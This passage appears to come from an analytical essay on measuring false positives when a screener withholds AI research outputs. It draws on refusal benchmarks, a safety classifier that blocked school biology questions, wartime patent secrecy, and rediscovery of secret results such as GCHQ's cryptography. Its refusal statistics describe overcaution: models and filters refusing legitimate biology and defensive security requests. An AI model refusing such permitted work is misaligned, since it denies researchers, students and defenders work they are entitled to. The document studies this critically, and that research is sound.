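| GPT-5.5 | 58% | about 2% or less |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 24% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 2% to 5% |

Some of the gap must come from the requests, since BioTIER's harmless ones tend to be short and conceptual, while those in RefusalBench are for working methods. But this difference can't easily explain the results for Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi refused fewer than 30% of the *dangerous* requests in BioTIER, so it is hard to see why it would decline to design a molecule that binds to a human protein. The two teams probably ran the model or scored its answers differently, so anyone who quotes a single benchmark figure as a model's false-positive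 rate should be cautious.

Results also go out of date quickly. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models within weeks, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 28 percentage points more of the dangerous requests than before, and GPT-5.5 refused 15 points fewer. Their answers to harmless requests barely changed. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a summary by the organisation behind the test, concludes that a model can become safer without refusing more harmless requests, and Gemini is an example. Developers have begun to report their own scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam refused 65% of the dangerous requests and came second out of 13.

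*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a back-test, with 61 routine tasks adapted from published research. One asks for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as researchers might request when developing antivenoms. The team also invented 46 tasks with a hidden danger, such as a request to produce a protein that turns out to be a toxin when the attached file is inspected. The 16 combinations they tested, each a model and the software that runs it, refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the dangerous ones. Nearly all refused the routine tasks more often, which is worse than refusing the same number of tasks at random.

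Most of these refusals came from filters that AI companies run in front of their models, and the filters seem to react to words such as "pathogen". But the researchers also asked models to judge whether a task was acceptable instead of doing it, which is closer to a screener's job. In this role GPT-5.5 itself turned down 20% of the routine tasks, compared with 4% when it was asked to do them. The filters blocked another 40% in both cases. Few tasks got past the filters, so this is only tentative evidence that a model asked to look for danger will find more of it in legitimate research.

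*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 real requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer networks against professional attackers. Because the students made these requests while competing, we know their purpose was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, counting uselessly vague answers as refusals. They refused none of the requests about analysing logs but 43.8% of those about hardening a system against attack, which is among the most defensive kinds of security work.

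The models refused 21.8% of the students' requests that mentioned permission or the competition, and 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues removed those statements from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. An AI screener might likewise be more likely to withhold a paper that opens by stressing its defensive purpose. A facility could test this by screening the same harmless papers with and without that opening.

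### Claude Fable 5 and the 85% figure

The best-documented correction of an overcautious screen concerns Claude Fable 5. Anthropic launched the model in mid-2026 with almost all biology questions blocked because it had concluded that the model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. Waiting for a more precise screen would have delayed every other use by weeks or months, so Anthropic accepted what The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* calls "a flood of false positives". A smaller AI system, the classifier, checked each request and sent the blocked ones to an older, less capable model. The company calls this a fallback.

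According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, while another testing company, Artificial Analysis, saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index. These figures are compatible because most of the index has nothing to do with biology.

The *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a small test with 120 known items, all multiple-choice questions from a standard exam collection. The classifier blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology, one of which was about natural selection in giraffes. It blocked 11 of the 15 on virology and none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. An older Claude model answered all 120. The write-up emphasizes that the classifier blocked more questions on school biology than on virology, but with 15 questions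 in each group that difference could be chance. We can be fairly confident that the classifier was blocking more than three-quarters of school biology questions. It blocked none of the 15 questions on computer security, where Vals AI had seen almost total refusal, so here too the result depended on the choice of questions.

Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules to specify in detail which benign uses were exempt, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. On 7 August it announced that biology fallbacks had fallen by about 85% in its tests. People could now ask about symptoms, laboratory results or biology homework. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that this left the model unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

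We can, however, use the 85% to estimate how often the old classifier blocked harmless requests. Suppose it blocked 1,000 biology requests and the new one blocks 150 of them. By Anthropic's revised standard, 850 of the old blocks were unnecessary. At least 85% of the requests the old classifier blocked were therefore benign, provided the new one isn't letting dangerous requests through. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches them.

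But we can't work out the new false-positive rate from this. If 140 of the 150 requests still blocked are hazardous, the new classifier stops 10 of the 860 benign requests, or about 1%. If only 50 are hazardous, it stops 100 of 950, or about 11%. Many of the remaining blocks are also deliberate. When the classifier stops a chemist who is designing an ordinary medicine, it is correctly applying a rule that is too broad.

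The figure is an even worse measure of value. Suppose that the 850 unblocked requests were everyday questions worth one unit each, and that the other 150 came from professional researchers and were worth 100 units each. The change would have removed 85% of the blocks but restored only about 5% of the value. Even 5% is too high, because the older model was already answering the everyday questions, presumably most of them well, so the student with the giraffe question, for example, lost almost nothing. A researcher whose problem only the stronger model could solve lost the whole answer. She may now have a way round the block, since Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites life scientists to apply for advanced capabilities through a verification programme, but the 85% doesn't include anything she gains from that.

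Fable 5's users at least knew when the classifier had blocked them, and anyone with an account and a few exam questions could measure how often it did. A closed facility could allow a similar check by letting outsiders submit harmless papers to its screener and publish the results.

### Whether the results carry over to AI research

Back-testing a screener on papers from ten years ago differs from screening new work by agents in a closed facility. The screener may release an old discovery because it is already in textbooks and releasing it again changes nothing. That reason doesn't apply to a new discovery, so a back-test probably makes the screener look less cautious than it is. Published papers are also a selected group, so a back-test can't include the kinds of work that nobody has ever been willing to release.

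More recent papers would be closer to the agents' work, but their later use is still unknown. A more ambitious remedy is to give the agents only the literature up to some date, ask them a question that people answered afterwards, and screen what they write. The output is then the agents' own, and the later use of the human answer shows roughly what it was worth. This works only if the model was trained on nothing from after that date, and training such a model would be expensive.

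An AI screener may also recognise a famous paper. It was probably trained on the paper and on later texts showing that the paper won prizes and led to no disaster, and it won't have that information about a real output. Removing the names won't hide a well-known result, but the facility can ask the model to identify each paper, then compare how often it stops the papers it identifies and the ones it doesn't. Suppose it identifies 600 of the 1,000 papers and stops 6 of them (1%), and stops 44 of the other 400 (11%). The overall rate is 5%, but 11% is the better guide because the agents' outputs will all be unfamiliar. It is still an imperfect guide, since famous papers may differ from obscure ones in other ways.

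A screening model could also do well because its developer trained it on the test. Wintermute and colleagues have made only two of their 107 tasks public, which reduces this risk. SecureBio shares BioTIER with AI developers on request so that they can check their models before release, but a developer can also use the questions to tune a model to pass. Outsiders who test a closed facility should keep their papers private until the test is over.

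The most serious objection is that someone has to decide which items are harmless. RefusalBench and BioSecBench-Refusal classify nearly identical requests differently. RefusalBench puts designing a molecule that binds to a bacterial toxin in its most dangerous group and gives a model credit for refusing. BioSecBench-Refusal treats designing one that binds to a cobra toxin as a routine task and counts a refusal as caution about legitimate work. Wintermute and colleagues acknowledge that their routine tasks aren't "perfectly safe", and that a model that refuses them is merely stricter than the journals that published the research.

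Disputed labels can change a result considerably. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused about 24% of BioTIER's 144 harmless requests, equivalent to 34. If a stricter panel decided that 17 of those 34 were hazardous, the false-positive rate would fall to 17 out of 127, or 13%. Testers can address this by having several panels label the items and reporting a rate for each panel. They can also look for cases like the student competition, where the setting makes the correct label clear.

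A facility can check a back-test against the highest false-positive rate its own records allow, which is 5.9% in the running example. If a back-test gave 20%, the test papers must have been more alarming than what the agents usually write. If it gave 2%, only about 190 of the 590 withheld outputs, roughly a third, would be benign. If cleared experts then judged 84% of a sample benign, the two methods would disagree, most likely because the published papers were easier to recognise as harmless than the agents' work.

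## What happened when secret inventions were released

A back-test uses papers that nobody withheld, so it can show which ones a screener would have stopped but not what would have happened without them. For that we need work that a government kept secret and later released. Patents are the best source, because the US patent office can order inventors to keep an invention secret, has done so thousands of times, and has lifted most of the orders. Patents also cite the earlier patents they build on, so economists can check whether secrecy reduced follow-on work (later research or invention that builds on an earlier result).

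### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

In July 1940 Congress gave the patent office power to impose secrecy on any invention whose disclosure might harm public safety or defence. Inventors had no right of appeal, and those who disobeyed could lose their patent rights and, after an amendment in 1941, go to prison for up to two years. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) estimates that the office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during the war, roughly one for every 25 patent applications. They covered many fields, including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber.

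The procedure was much like screening research outputs. Patent examiners forwarded any application related to defence to staff from four government agencies for review. The patent office would make an invention secret at one agency's request, but would lift a secrecy order early only if all four agreed. An official wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave orders in force. A reviewer at the War Production Board said he asked whether an invention had a direct bearing on the war and whether the enemy could use it, which did not require him to consider what other American inventors would lose from the secrecy.

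On 30 August 1945 the patent office announced that it would cancel all the orders three months later, except where an agency asked for an exemption. By the end of the year fewer than 800 remained, most of them on nuclear energy.

Gross searched government archives and identified 8,475 of the secret applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. These patents received more than 1.5 times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year. Officials had evidently picked out the more important inventions, which supports the suspicion that screeners tend to stop valuable work. If each of the 495 false positives in the running example were worth 1.5 times as much as a released benign output, they would make up 5% of the benign outputs but 7.3% of their total value.

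### Comparing early and late filings

Because officials chose important inventions, a simple comparison of secret and public patents would hide any damage from secrecy. To avoid this problem, Gross relied on most of the secrecy orders ending together. An invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one from the spring of 1945 only for a few months. He compared secret patents with public ones from the same field and filing year, then looked at how the gap changed from one filing year to the next. If officials applied the same standard throughout, their preference for important inventions affects the gap equally in every year, so any change in it is due to the length of secrecy.

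The table shows his results for patent owners who had no research contract with the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the agency that organised wartime research, but the delays in the middle column are averages for all owners.

| Filing year | Extra years until a secret patent was granted | Change since 1940 in a secret patent's relative chance of any citation |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1940 | 2.5 | – |
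| 1941 | 2.3 | +2.6 points |
| 1942 | 1.3 | +4.8 points |
| 1943 | 0.8 | +8.6 points |
| 1944 | 0.4 | +6.9 points |
| 1945 | 0.2 | +12.9 points |

About 86% of these owners' patents were cited at least once by 1979, so a rise of 12.9 percentage points means that the 1945 secret patents were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those from 1940. The 95% interval is wide, from about 4 to 22 points. Secret patents filed in 1940 were 6.5 points less likely to be cited than patents that officials had reviewed and left public, while those filed in 1945 were 6.4 points more likely, as we would expect of important inventions that were secret only briefly.

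The 15% applies only to a minority of the secret inventions, because contractors held 60% to 80% of the secret patents and theirs showed no such effect. With all owners combined, the rise was only 3 points, which could easily be chance.

One possible reason is that contractors could get permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers. If so, a closed facility that shows withheld work to approved readers may preserve much of the follow-on research. But the contractors were also mostly large companies, such as Bell Labs and General Electric, and had a government customer for their work, so we can't be sure sharing was the reason.

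The gap between long and short secrecy was largest, at 23 and 19 points, for citations from patents filed three and four years after the original. From the fifth year on, Gross found no clear difference. For an invention from 1940, the third and fourth years fell during the war, when it was still secret. It seems that a generation of follow-on inventions was lost, but that inventors did not abandon these lines of work permanently.

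The patent office began printing citations only in February 1947, so many early citations are missing, more of them for the 1940 patents than for the 1945 ones. Since secret patents were better than average, the fuller record for later years could by itself make later secret patents appear to pull ahead. But the patents that officials reviewed and left public were also better than average, and they show no such rise. Gross found a similar pattern when he tracked new technical words in patent titles, a method that doesn't depend on citation records, though fewer than 100 of those words came from secret patents.

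A bigger limitation for estimating value is that the effect showed up only in whether a patent received one or two citations. Gross detected no effect on the chance of receiving four or more. If a few inventions account for most of the value, we can't tell from this study whether secrecy held those inventions back.

Secrecy also seems to have changed what companies worked on. Patent owners without contracts were about 40 percentage points less likely to patent in a field in 1946–50 if all their patents there had become secret than if hardly any had. The effect was smaller but still present in the late 1950s. The people who choose questions for AI agents might likewise give up on fields where the screener keeps withholding the answers.

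The delay was shorter for products. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer, for new chemical terms from patent titles. Terms from secret patents were almost absent in 1944 and 1946, but by 1949 they appeared about as often as terms from public patents.

### Whether the secrecy worked

These costs should be weighed against what the secrecy achieved. Gross took 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles between 1940 and 1945 and counted their use in the full text of public patents and in Google's collection of scanned books. Gross gives "radar", "fission" and "penicillin" as examples of words from secret patents. Until 1945, writers used words from secret patents no differently from words in public ones. Use of the words from secret patents then jumped and stayed high. Words from patents that officials had reviewed and left public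 showed no jump in books.

This is decent evidence that the inventions stayed out of public discussion. It is weaker evidence that the patent office's orders kept them out, because the military was also classifying research on the same subjects. It also doesn't show what enemy governments knew, because spies would not have published books about what they learned on subjects such as radar.

### Looking at the patents behind a secret one

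Gross compared longer and shorter periods of secrecy. In *Do patents enable disclosure?*, de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) compared secrecy with disclosure. They studied patents filed between 1982 and 2000, when secrecy orders lasted one year and agencies could renew them. They found 2,542 patents whose orders the government had later lifted, and excluded the 421 with foreign owners.

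Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so its citation count is zero during that time whether or not secrecy does any damage. De Rassenfosse and colleagues therefore studied citations to the published patents that the secret patent had cited, which they call its antecedents. For example, a public patent might describe a new ceramic, and a second inventor might patent a tougher version. If the second patent is public, other people may improve on it and cite the original ceramic patent as well. Keeping it secret prevents some of those improvements, so the original patent collects fewer citations.

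To estimate the missing citations, they needed similar antecedents that had led to a public patent instead. They matched patents at two levels:

1. They paired each secret patent with public patents from the same technical class and application year. All of these had gone through examiners who had also handled a secret one.
2. They then paired the antecedents of the secret patents with the antecedents of the public ones. Each pair had the same class, the same application year and the same kind of owner, American or foreign. Both patents also had exactly the same number of citations up to the year when the secrecy order arrived.

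Because of the second step, the two antecedents in a pair looked equally promising until one of them led to a secret invention. In this period the office published patents only when it granted them, typically about two years after filing, so a short secrecy order would not have hidden an invention for longer than usual. The main analysis therefore covers orders of at least three years, which leaves 505 antecedents of secret patents and 1,244 of public ones.

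During the secrecy period, patents in the first group received an average of 2.33 citations each, and those in the second received 3.72. The table gives the estimated fall in citations after allowing for other differences between the patents.

| Version of the analysis | Fall during secrecy | Fall including five more years |
|---|---:|---:|
| Main estimate | 41% | 45% |
| Orders of at least six years | 43% | 48% |
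| Stricter matching | 50% | 55% |
| Statistical model designed for counts | 29% | 33% |

These percentages are the missing citations divided by the average for both groups together. To find the share of expected citations that went missing, we should divide by the second group's average alone, which lowers the main estimates to 36% and 40%.

The shortfall kept growing after the orders were lifted, from about 1.4 citations per antecedent during secrecy to 2.5 by five years after publication. The gap in Gross's data faded, but he followed patents for up to 25 years, so the later inventions may also have caught up eventually.

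As a check, de Rassenfosse and colleagues repeated the analysis for orders that lasted less than a year, which should have had no effect, and found none. The check is weak for the secrecy period itself, when the antecedents averaged less than one citation each, because the result is compatible with a fall of almost half. It is more convincing over the longer period, where it rules out a fall of more than about a fifth.

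A real loss of inventions is the more likely explanation for the fall in citations, although nobody can observe inventions that never reached the patent office. If inventors had kept working but stopped applying for patents, or if the government had made their follow-on patents secret too, the fall should have been concentrated among defence contractors and in sensitive fields. But citations also fell from companies that were not defence contractors and from fields that had no secrecy orders. The researchers also counted later patents with similar text, whether or not they cited the secret invention, and found about a quarter fewer during secrecy.

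The effect also depended on distance. Citations from within 100 kilometres of the antecedent's owner did not clearly fall, while those from more than 1,000 kilometres away fell by about a third. People nearby probably had other ways of learning about the technology or were already working on similar problems. Agents in a closed facility can't talk to anyone outside, so outsiders lack those other ways of learning about the work, and the facility's secrecy might do more damage than a typical secrecy order.

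Auditors at a closed facility could use the same method without releasing anything, since they can see which published papers each withheld output cites. They could check whether those papers attract less follow-on work than the papers cited by similar released outputs. This would work best in small fields. If a withheld output cites a famous paper that thousands of others build on, withholding it will make no visible difference to that paper's follow-on work.

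### Faster publication of ordinary patents

Secrecy orders mostly affect military technology, but a change in the law allows a similar comparison for ordinary inventions. Before 2000, the American patent office kept applications secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. A law passed in 1999 required the office to publish most new applications 18 months after filing. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate to oppose early publication, arguing that it would harm inventors and lead to fewer new inventions.

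Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, studied 316,563 American applications from 1998 to 2003 whose owners had also applied for a European patent on the same invention. The European office had always published applications after 18 months, so citations to the European "twins" show how citations would have changed without the new law. After the law took effect, the American patents received 14.7% more citations over ten years relative to their twins, and the first few citations arrived 25% to 29% sooner. The working paper estimates that publication came about two years sooner on average, while the 2023 journal version estimates about 1.5 years.

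The 14.7% probably understates the loss from real secrecy, because American inventors could already have read about the same inventions in the European office's publications before the law changed. The study therefore measures the benefit of making public information easier to find, whereas readers can't find a withheld paper at all.

Hegde and colleagues also found signs of less duplicated research. Very similar patents overlapped less after the change, and applicants abandoned fewer applications. Companies in the fields with the longest delays, which gained most from faster publication, spent more on research. A closed facility's secrecy could likewise lead outsiders to pay for research its agents have already done, and an estimate of the value lost should include that waste.

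### The bird flu papers

The two bird flu papers of 2011 are a rare example of dual-use research that journals published in full after an advisory board had wanted details removed. When the US government passed the board's advice on to the journals in December 2011, it was also working on a way to give approved scientists the full details (CIDRAP News, *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, 2011). The board had no legal power over the journals. On 30 March 2012, after reading revised manuscripts, the board recommended publishing both papers in full (CIDRAP News, *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, 2012), and the journals then published them.

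It is hard to establish how much good the papers did. Supporters expected them to help with vaccines and with spotting dangerous strains early. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, gives reasons for doubt, for example that a natural pandemic strain might differ from the laboratory ones and that international surveillance might be too weak to find a dangerous virus in time. These arguments concern what the papers could achieve, so they don't establish whether any vaccine or warning came from them.

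Even if the papers were rarely used, that would not prove they had little value, because other restrictions limited how much follow-on work scientists could do. In early 2012 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on work that could make the virus spread more easily between mammals, and the pause lasted more than eight months, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told the National Academies workshop that gaps in knowledge of the H5N1 virus now circulating in birds and cows are tied to how hard it has been to do research in this area.

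Follow-on work also worried the board. Butler and Ledford report in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that the board feared more laboratories would start working on the viruses, making an accidental release more likely. Each new experiment would add to the papers' citation counts and so look like a benefit, although the board would have counted some as harmful.

The board may have been right both to make its first recommendation and to reverse it, since the second decision followed months of debate and concerned revised manuscripts. A closed facility should keep every version of a disputed paper and record what changed between decisions, so that an auditor can tell whether the screener corrected a mistake or approved a safer paper.

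### Lifted orders and mistaken orders

The patent office lifted about 93% of its wartime secrecy orders in 1945 or earlier. Many of those orders may still have been justified when they were issued. A new radar design could have helped Germany in 1943, but disclosing it was much safer by December 1945, after Germany and Japan had surrendered.

Suppose our closed facility reviewed its 590 withheld outputs after five years and released 549 (93%) of them. In the running example, 495 of the withheld outputs were benign from the start, so the other 54 released must have become harmless since. An outsider who knew only the release rate couldn't tell the two groups apart, so anywhere from 0 to 549 of the released outputs could have been false positives. The release rate therefore gives only an upper limit on the screener's false positives, and even that limit fails if some of the outputs still withheld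 are benign.

The 1945 cancellation is especially poor evidence about individual decisions because it was a blanket order. Agencies listed the inventions they wanted to keep secret, and the rest became public without anyone having to decide they were safe, so some may still have been hazardous.

Individual reviews during the war led to far fewer releases. The archives of the Office of Scientific Research and Development cover 4,837 secrecy orders and record only 311 cancellations, about 6%. That isn't an error rate either, because all four agencies had to agree to each cancellation and the process could take six months. The same programme produced release rates of 6% and 93%, depending mainly on whether officials had to justify releasing an invention or keeping it secret.

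Studies of released work also leave out whatever is still secret. Gross excluded Manhattan Project patents because they typically stayed secret for a decade or more. De Rassenfosse and colleagues could study only patents whose secrecy orders the government had lifted. Neither study includes harmless inventions that are still secret because nobody has reviewed them, which are the kind of mistake a facility would most want to find.

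Some of the inventions in these studies really were hazardous while they were secret, so withholding them was correct even though follow-on work was lost. Neither study shows how much of the lost work would have built on harmless inventions.

### Using the figures for AI research

Despite these reservations, a facility can use the patent studies as a starting point. Suppose the lines of research behind the 495 false positives would have produced 2,000 further papers during the period of secrecy if the screener had released the outputs. De Rassenfosse and colleagues' estimates for that period, 29% to 50%, imply that withholding the outputs would prevent between 580 and 1,000 of those papers. This range reflects only the choice of statistical method, and the differences between patents and AI research could easily change the result by more.

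A secrecy order also delays the patent. While the order lasted, companies had no exclusive right to sell their inventions and often couldn't sell them at all. Some of the fall in follow-on work may have come from this lost income rather than from lost knowledge. A closed facility that publishes its papers freely doesn't rely on patents for its reward, so that part of the effect might not apply to it.

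Gross found that secrecy had no clear effect on how often companies cited their own patents, presumably because they still knew about their secret inventions and could keep building on them. Agents in a closed facility could also build on withheld papers, but their results would have to pass the same screener, which might well withhold them for the same reason.

Short delays probably matter more for papers than they did for patents. Secrecy orders that lasted less than a year did no visible harm, because the patent office would not have published those patents any sooner. A facility can publish a paper the day the agents finish it, so even a few months' delay gives others less time to use it. But research outside the facility may now move so fast that someone else soon finds the same result, which would make the loss smaller.

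Citations also measure human benefit poorly. A patent that improves a missile and one that improves a heart valve each add one citation to the patents they build on. An inventor who can't follow up a secret idea usually works on something else, which may be nearly as useful, so a 40% fall in one line of research could mean a much smaller loss overall. Gross notes that the fields with the most wartime secrecy were growing fast both before and after the war. That suggests secrecy had a limited effect on the total amount of invention, but he had no clean comparison group to test this.

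A facility could collect better evidence from its own releases. Suppose it rereads its withheld outputs every year, finds 100 that are now safe, and has enough staff to prepare only 50 for immediate publication. It could choose those 50 by lottery and publish the other 50 six months later. The two groups would differ only by chance, so comparing how much people used each group over the same period, starting at the first release, would show how much use is lost to six months of secrecy. Every output in the lottery would already have passed a safety review, and the delay would come from the staff shortage. The comparison would provide no evidence about the outputs that reviewers had decided to keep secret.

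## Valuing a result by how long the world goes without it

Delaying a paper by six months deprives the public of six months of use only if nobody else publishes the same result in the meantime. To value a false positive, we therefore have to compare what happens if the screener releases the output today with what happens if the screener withholds it and the world waits until someone else finds the result or the facility reverses its decision. The value lost is the difference between the two, which may be a small part of what the result is worth.

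Suppose the agents find a way to make an industrial enzyme more stable, and it would save manufacturers $1 million a year indefinitely. If each year's benefit counts for 3% less than the previous year's, the method is worth about $33 million. But if a university laboratory would have published the same method 18 months later, withholding it costs the world only about $1.5 million.

### The simple case

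Nobody knows in advance how long the rediscovery time will be. The simplest assumption is that, as long as nobody has found the result, someone is equally likely to find it in any given month. Let k be the rate of rediscovery per year, so that the average wait is 1/k years. Let v be the yearly benefit of having the result and r the discount rate. The chance that the world is still waiting after t years is e<sup>−kt</sup>, and a benefit that far off counts for e<sup>−rt</sup> of its value today. Adding up the expected benefits missed at every future moment gives

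expected loss = ∫ v e<sup>−(r + k)t</sup> dt = v / (r + k),

where the integral runs from now into the indefinite future. With r at 3%, the loss is 4.3 years of benefit when k is 0.2 (an average wait of five years) and about half a year of benefit when k is 2 (an average wait of six months).

If the facility will release the output after T years in any case, the sum stops there, and

expected loss = v (1 − e<sup>−(r + k)T</sup>) / (r + k).

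The table gives the loss in years of benefit for several rates and release dates.

| Rediscovery rate k | Never released | Released after 5 years | Released after 1 year |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 33 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 12.5 | 4.1 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

A promise to release all withheld outputs after five years prevents most of the loss on results that nobody else would find, but almost none of the loss on results that others will find within months. A facility that can reread only some of its withheld outputs should therefore start with the valuable ones that outsiders are least likely to find.

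The choice of discount rate matters a great deal only when the wait for a result is very long. Some people object to any discounting when the benefit is a life saved. At k = 0.2, dropping a 3% discount rate raises the loss only from 4.3 years of benefit to 5. At k = 0.02, it raises the loss from 20 years to 50.

### Where the simple case goes wrong

The formula assumes that benefits start at publication and then stay constant. But a new drug suggested by a paper may need ten years of trials whenever the paper comes out, so a delay in publication moves the whole stream of benefits later. If V is the full worth of the paper, counted from the day of publication, the expected loss is V × r / (r + k), which is 13% of V when k is 0.2 and 1.5% when k is 2. For a constant benefit, V equals v/r, so this gives the same answer as before.

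Other benefits are available only during a fixed period. Suppose the output is a vaccine design that would help only during an epidemic lasting one year. With k at 2, rediscovery takes six months on average, and withholding the design loses about 43% of its value instead of 1.5%. A facility should therefore check whether each output's benefits can be postponed.

Some follow-on work may also be lost permanently, though the patent studies disagree about how common this is. Even a small permanent loss can outweigh the temporary loss. If 5% of the yearly benefit never returns, the total loss rises from 0.49 to 2.1 years of benefit at k = 2, and from 4.3 to 5.8 years at k = 0.2.

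The money outsiders spend duplicating the research adds to the loss. If rediscovering a result costs as much as half a year of its benefit, this spending doubles the loss at k = 2 but adds only about 10% at k = 0.2. Both figures are too low if several teams try and fail before one succeeds.

Finally, withholding a result can change k. A mathematician who hears that a company has already solved a problem may decide not to spend three years on it. If such rumours cut k from 2 to 0.2, the loss becomes nearly nine times as large. The news may instead attract people who had never thought about the problem, as it did when Google announced a secret result in 2026.

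### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

The best-known rediscovery began at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. In the 1960s two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, and distributing the keys was difficult for the armed forces. Ellis recounts in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that the idea of doing without a shared key came to him in bed one night. In January 1970 he wrote up a proof that this was possible in principle, but his method required impossibly large tables. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. It was essentially the RSA algorithm, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described in April 1977.

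GCHQ kept the algorithm secret for 24 years, until December 1997, but the world went without it for only 3.4 years. At a 3% discount rate, losing a constant benefit for 24 years is equivalent to losing 17 years' worth of it upfront, while losing it for 3.4 years is equivalent to losing 3.2 years' worth. Measuring the loss by how long GCHQ kept the secret would therefore overstate it about fivefold.

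The gap depends on which dates we use. About six years passed between Ellis's general idea and 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman suggested it publicly. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, invented what we now call Diffie-Hellman key exchange and wrote it up in August 1976, three months before Diffie and Hellman published theirs. But Ellis says Williamson had thought of it much earlier, and *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) dates the invention to 1974. The gap for key exchange is therefore anywhere from three months to almost three years. A closed facility can avoid this ambiguity by counting from the day an output reaches the screener.

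Public-key cryptography is now the foundation of most security protocols in regular use on the internet, according to *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, a US government profile. It would be a mistake to use the value of those present-day uses as v, because the world missed only what people would have done with the method between 1973 and 1977, when few of them had a computer network to protect. Earlier publication might have led to some later uses sooner, but it could not have brought online shopping forward by three years.

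Schneier doubts that GCHQ's work would have been worth much even then, because the agency had the mathematics without understanding its significance. Armies pass keys down the chain of command, so soldiers rarely need to write securely to strangers, and nobody at GCHQ thought of digital signatures. This explains well why GCHQ made so little of the idea, but it is a weaker argument that publication would have achieved little, since academics who read Cocks's note in 1973 might have seen uses that he didn't. GCHQ's failure to see those uses also gives us a reason to distrust a facility's own estimates of v, because the people who withhold a result may not know what to do with it.

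### Google's secret circuits

Rediscovery was much quicker in 2026. In March, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues announced in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) that Google had designed two quantum circuits (sequences of operations for a quantum computer) that could break the cryptography behind Bitcoin. One needed 1,200 logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum memory) and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that use most of the computing resources. The other needed 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. They estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run the circuits, nearly a twentyfold reduction on earlier work.

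Babbush and colleagues thought people should know what resources the attack requires, so that they would upgrade in time, but not how to carry it out. They therefore published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check a claim without learning the secret behind it. They wrote a program that runs a circuit on about 9,000 random inputs, tests whether it correctly performs the most resource-intensive step of the attack, and counts its qubits and gates. The proof shows that they ran this program on some circuit and that the circuit passed within the stated limits.

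Bugs in the program let Keegan Ryan, a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits, get false claims past it, as described in the company's *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026). If he gave a gate an invalid code number, the program would carry out the operation without counting it. He could also use the same qubit as a gate's input and output, which erased the qubit in a way a real quantum circuit can't. He produced a proof, valid by Google's own checks, of a circuit that used no Toffoli gates. Google has since fixed the program, and the bugs didn't affect its scientific claims. A closed facility might use proofs like these to convince outsiders that it holds a result, but outsiders would have to trust the checking program as well as the mathematics.

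Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, then published complete circuits with about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and between 6.5% and 10% fewer Toffoli gates. The preprint came out on 1 June, almost exactly two months after the announcement, according to Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*. Bischoff, in *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs*, writes that the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days, but Gidney is in a better position to know because he found the original improvement at Google. The shorter figure may reflect a preprint on a related technique, which Trail of Bits noted had appeared within days.

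The two-month wait is counted from the announcement. Gidney had found the improvement about a year before Schrottenloher's preprint, so the world went without it for about a year. Not all of that delay was due to secrecy, because Gidney often takes months to write up a result, but some of it was spent arguing about whether to publish. If we had to guess k from this one case, we would get about 1 a year counting from the discovery and about 6 a year counting from the announcement.

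The announcement probably did speed things up. Gidney thinks that publicity could multiply the number of people working on a small quantum computing problem a hundredfold, and that knowing a solution exists can be enough to find it. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest in which more than 100 people and their AI agents competed to improve circuits for the same step. Each circuit's score was its number of qubits multiplied by its number of Toffoli gates. By 26 July the contestants had cut the score from 10.75 billion to 1.5 billion, half that of Google's circuit, though the comparison is rough because the two circuits do slightly different jobs. Follow-on work therefore flourished without the secret circuits, but many people repeated what Google had already done.

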